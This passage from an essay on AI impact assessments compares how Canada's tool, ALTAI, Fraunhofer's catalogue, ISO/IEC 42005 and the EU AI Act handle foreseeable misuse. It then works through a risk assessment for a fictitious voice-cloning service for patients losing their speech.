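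This means that one more point for a system's measures can lower its impact level. Suppose a system has 96 risk points, or 57%. With 61 points for its measures, it is at level III, "high impact". With 62, its score falls to 81.6, or 48%, and it is at level II, "moderate impact". The total is also a poor measure of severity. The section on impacts is worth 52 points, fewer than the 55 for data, so a system with the worst possible answers on impacts and no points elsewhere would reach only 31%, which is level II.

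Another rule, which is worse for assessing misuse, requires departments that don't know the answer to a question to pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about protective measures, because the department gets no credit for measures it can't confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that has never investigated whether people could exploit its system may get a lower impact level than one that investigated and found a problem.

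Canada's assessment tool is much more open than ALTAI. Departments must publish their results, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page describes the tool as open source, so anyone can examine how it scores an answer. One of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a system that helps officers prioritise claims, shows a risk score of 30 and level I, which requires no peer review. A critic who finds this rating too lenient can read the published answers and point out which one is wrong.

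**Fraunhofer.** Poretschkin and colleagues first grade the possible damage in each of six areas. For safety and security, the grade is high if a malfunction could injure people or cause very high financial damage. It is medium if nobody could be directly injured but the financial damage could be high, and low if the damage would be moderate at worst, as with software that composes music. A low grade usually ends the examination of that area.

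If the grade is medium or high, the developer must specify the type and severity of possible injuries, how many people they would affect, the costs, the causes and the probability. The developer must also set a target for each criterion and explain why meeting it makes the risk acceptable. This assessment requires more evidence than any other in the table, and an outside examiner can run further tests instead of relying on the developer's.

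But the safety part of the catalogue covers malfunctions and leaves out risks that exist when the AI works correctly. A developer could therefore follow it carefully and never consider that a stalker might use a family-location feature.

The published ISO/IEC 42005 standard has a clause on failures and foreseeable misuse, which makes the subject hard to overlook. However, the definition is narrow. The final draft defines misuse as reasonably foreseeable if it can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". This includes predictable mistakes by children and elderly people, but arguably excludes crimes by people who were never intended users. An organisation that wants to cover crime has to add it under another heading, such as unintended uses.

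Article 27 requires deployers to describe how they will use the system in line with its intended purpose, how long and how often they will use it, whom it may affect, and the specific risks of harm to those people. They must also describe human oversight and what they will do if the harm occurs. Information about misuse comes mainly from the provider's instructions, which must mention foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If the provider overlooked a form of misuse, nothing may prompt the deployer to look for it. A company that sells an app directly to consumers doesn't have to complete this assessment.

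### A full answer for a voice-cloning service

The following company and its figures are fictitious. It serves 4,000 patients who are losing their speech, mostly to motor neurone disease. Patients record their voices while they can still speak. Later they choose words with an eye tracker, and a device speaks the words in their own voice. The software suggests whole sentences to save them effort.

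A company could answer ALTAI's questions on misuse and criticality levels with just "yes" after an hour's meeting. On the website, that answer might earn the same score as a thorough one.

A full answer starts with the people who might misuse the service and what they would want. The company asks patients, speech therapists and a fraud investigator as well as its own staff, and chooses three scenarios that need different kinds of evidence:

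- A stranger pretends to be a patient, uploads recordings of somebody else, and uses the cloned voice to get money from that person's relatives.
- A relative or carer uses a patient's finished voice without the patient's agreement.
- A clinic gives the device to stroke patients who have trouble finding or understanding words. This is inappropriate use, because the company designed the sentence suggestions for people whose language is intact.

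The company then sets its severity grades before looking at the results. It uses the four grades introduced earlier for the lawnmower, which range from 1 (a graze or an upsetting evening) to 4 (death or a trauma that leaves someone unable to live independently). Speaking in a patient's voice without consent counts as at least grade 2, even if the patient never finds out, because it violates the patient's integrity.

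Each function of the service also gets a criticality level:

- **High:** the company expects at least one case of grade 3 or worse a year, or can't show that the yearly chance of a grade 4 case is below 1%. Independent testers examine the function every six months.
- **Medium:** the company expects at least one grade 2 case a year. Its own staff test the function every year.
- **Low:** anything less. Ordinary quality control is enough.

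Last year the company refused 40 applications because the voice belonged to someone else. It also had 100 testers apply using colleagues' recordings, and caught 80 of them. If it caught real attempts at the same rate, the 40 refusals suggest 50 attempts, ten of which succeeded. If each cloned voice harms one person, that makes ten victims a year.

Most victims have weeks of anxiety (grade 2). Records of similar frauds suggest that 5% develop long-lasting depression (grade 3) and 0.05% take their own lives (grade 4). With ten victims a year, this means 0.5 grade 3 cases and a 0.5% chance of a death each year. Both are below the limits, so the identity check gets a medium level.

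That level is provisional, because real fraudsters may be better than the testers at getting past the check. The estimate may also overstate how much harm the service adds, since many fraudsters could use another cloning tool instead. The company records this but doesn't lower the level, because it has no evidence of how many would switch.

**The relative or carer.** With their permission, 400 patients' recordings from one year were reviewed by the company and the patients together. Four patients found something they hadn't said or agreed to, including a call in which a son impersonated his father to the bank. That suggests about 40 cases a year among all 4,000 patients, with a 95% range of roughly 10 to 100.

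None of the four cases involved medical treatment, where someone could, for instance, use a patient's voice to refuse a ventilator. But finding none among 400 patients is still compatible with a rate of about 0.75%, or 30 patients a year. To keep the yearly chance of a death below 1%, each of those 30 cases would need to have less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing one, and the company can't show that. Patients whose carers control them may also have been unable to take part. The function that controls who can use a finished voice therefore gets a high level.

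**The clinic.** Sales records show that clinics have given the device to about 100 stroke patients with language problems. In a supervised test, such patients chose a sentence they didn't mean 8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the intended patients. If each of the 100 answers 50 questions a year that affect treatment, 400 answers are wrong. Nurses notice nearly all of these mistakes, but clinic records suggest that they act on about one in 1,000:

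100 × 50 × 0.08 × 1/1,000 = 0.4 wrong treatments a year

Doctors judge that one in ten of these could be fatal, so the yearly chance of a death is about 4%. The sentence suggestions also get a high level. Here the evidence shows the risk is above the limit, whereas for relatives and carers the company doesn't know enough to rule that out.

| Scenario | Estimated cases a year | Usual grade | Worst plausible grade | Function and its level |
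|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger clones a voice for fraud | 10 victims | 2 | 4 | Identity check: medium |
| Relative or carer speaks as the patient | 10 to 100 patients | 2 | 4 | Access to finished voices: high |
| Clinic gives the device to unsuitable patients | 0.4 wrong treatments | 2 | 4 | Sentence suggestions: high |

The worst grade is the same in every row, so the company couldn't use it alone to decide which function to test hardest. The table also leaves out how far each harm can be repaired. A bank can refund a victim, but someone whose voice a criminal has copied can't change it as they would a stolen password.

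The estimates also show when the company has to look again. The identity check would reach both limits for a high level at 20 victims a year, because 5% of 20 is one case of grade 3 and 0.05% of 20 is a 1% chance of a death. At the current detection rate, this corresponds to 80 refused applications. It would also happen with only 40 refusals if the check caught just two thirds of the testers, since the 40 would then suggest 60 attempts. The company therefore reviews its answer if any of these things happens:

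- It refuses 80 false applications in a year, or a test catches no more than two thirds of the testers.
- Someone uses a patient's voice to make a decision about treatment.
- A clinic wants to give the device to a new group of patients.
- The company plans to change the sentence suggestions, enter another country or open the service to people who aren't patients.

The final draft of the ISO/IEC standard recommends doing the review before making a planned change. If false applications tripled next year, the company would know that its full answer was out of date. The bare "yes" would still be true, because the company did once assess the risk.
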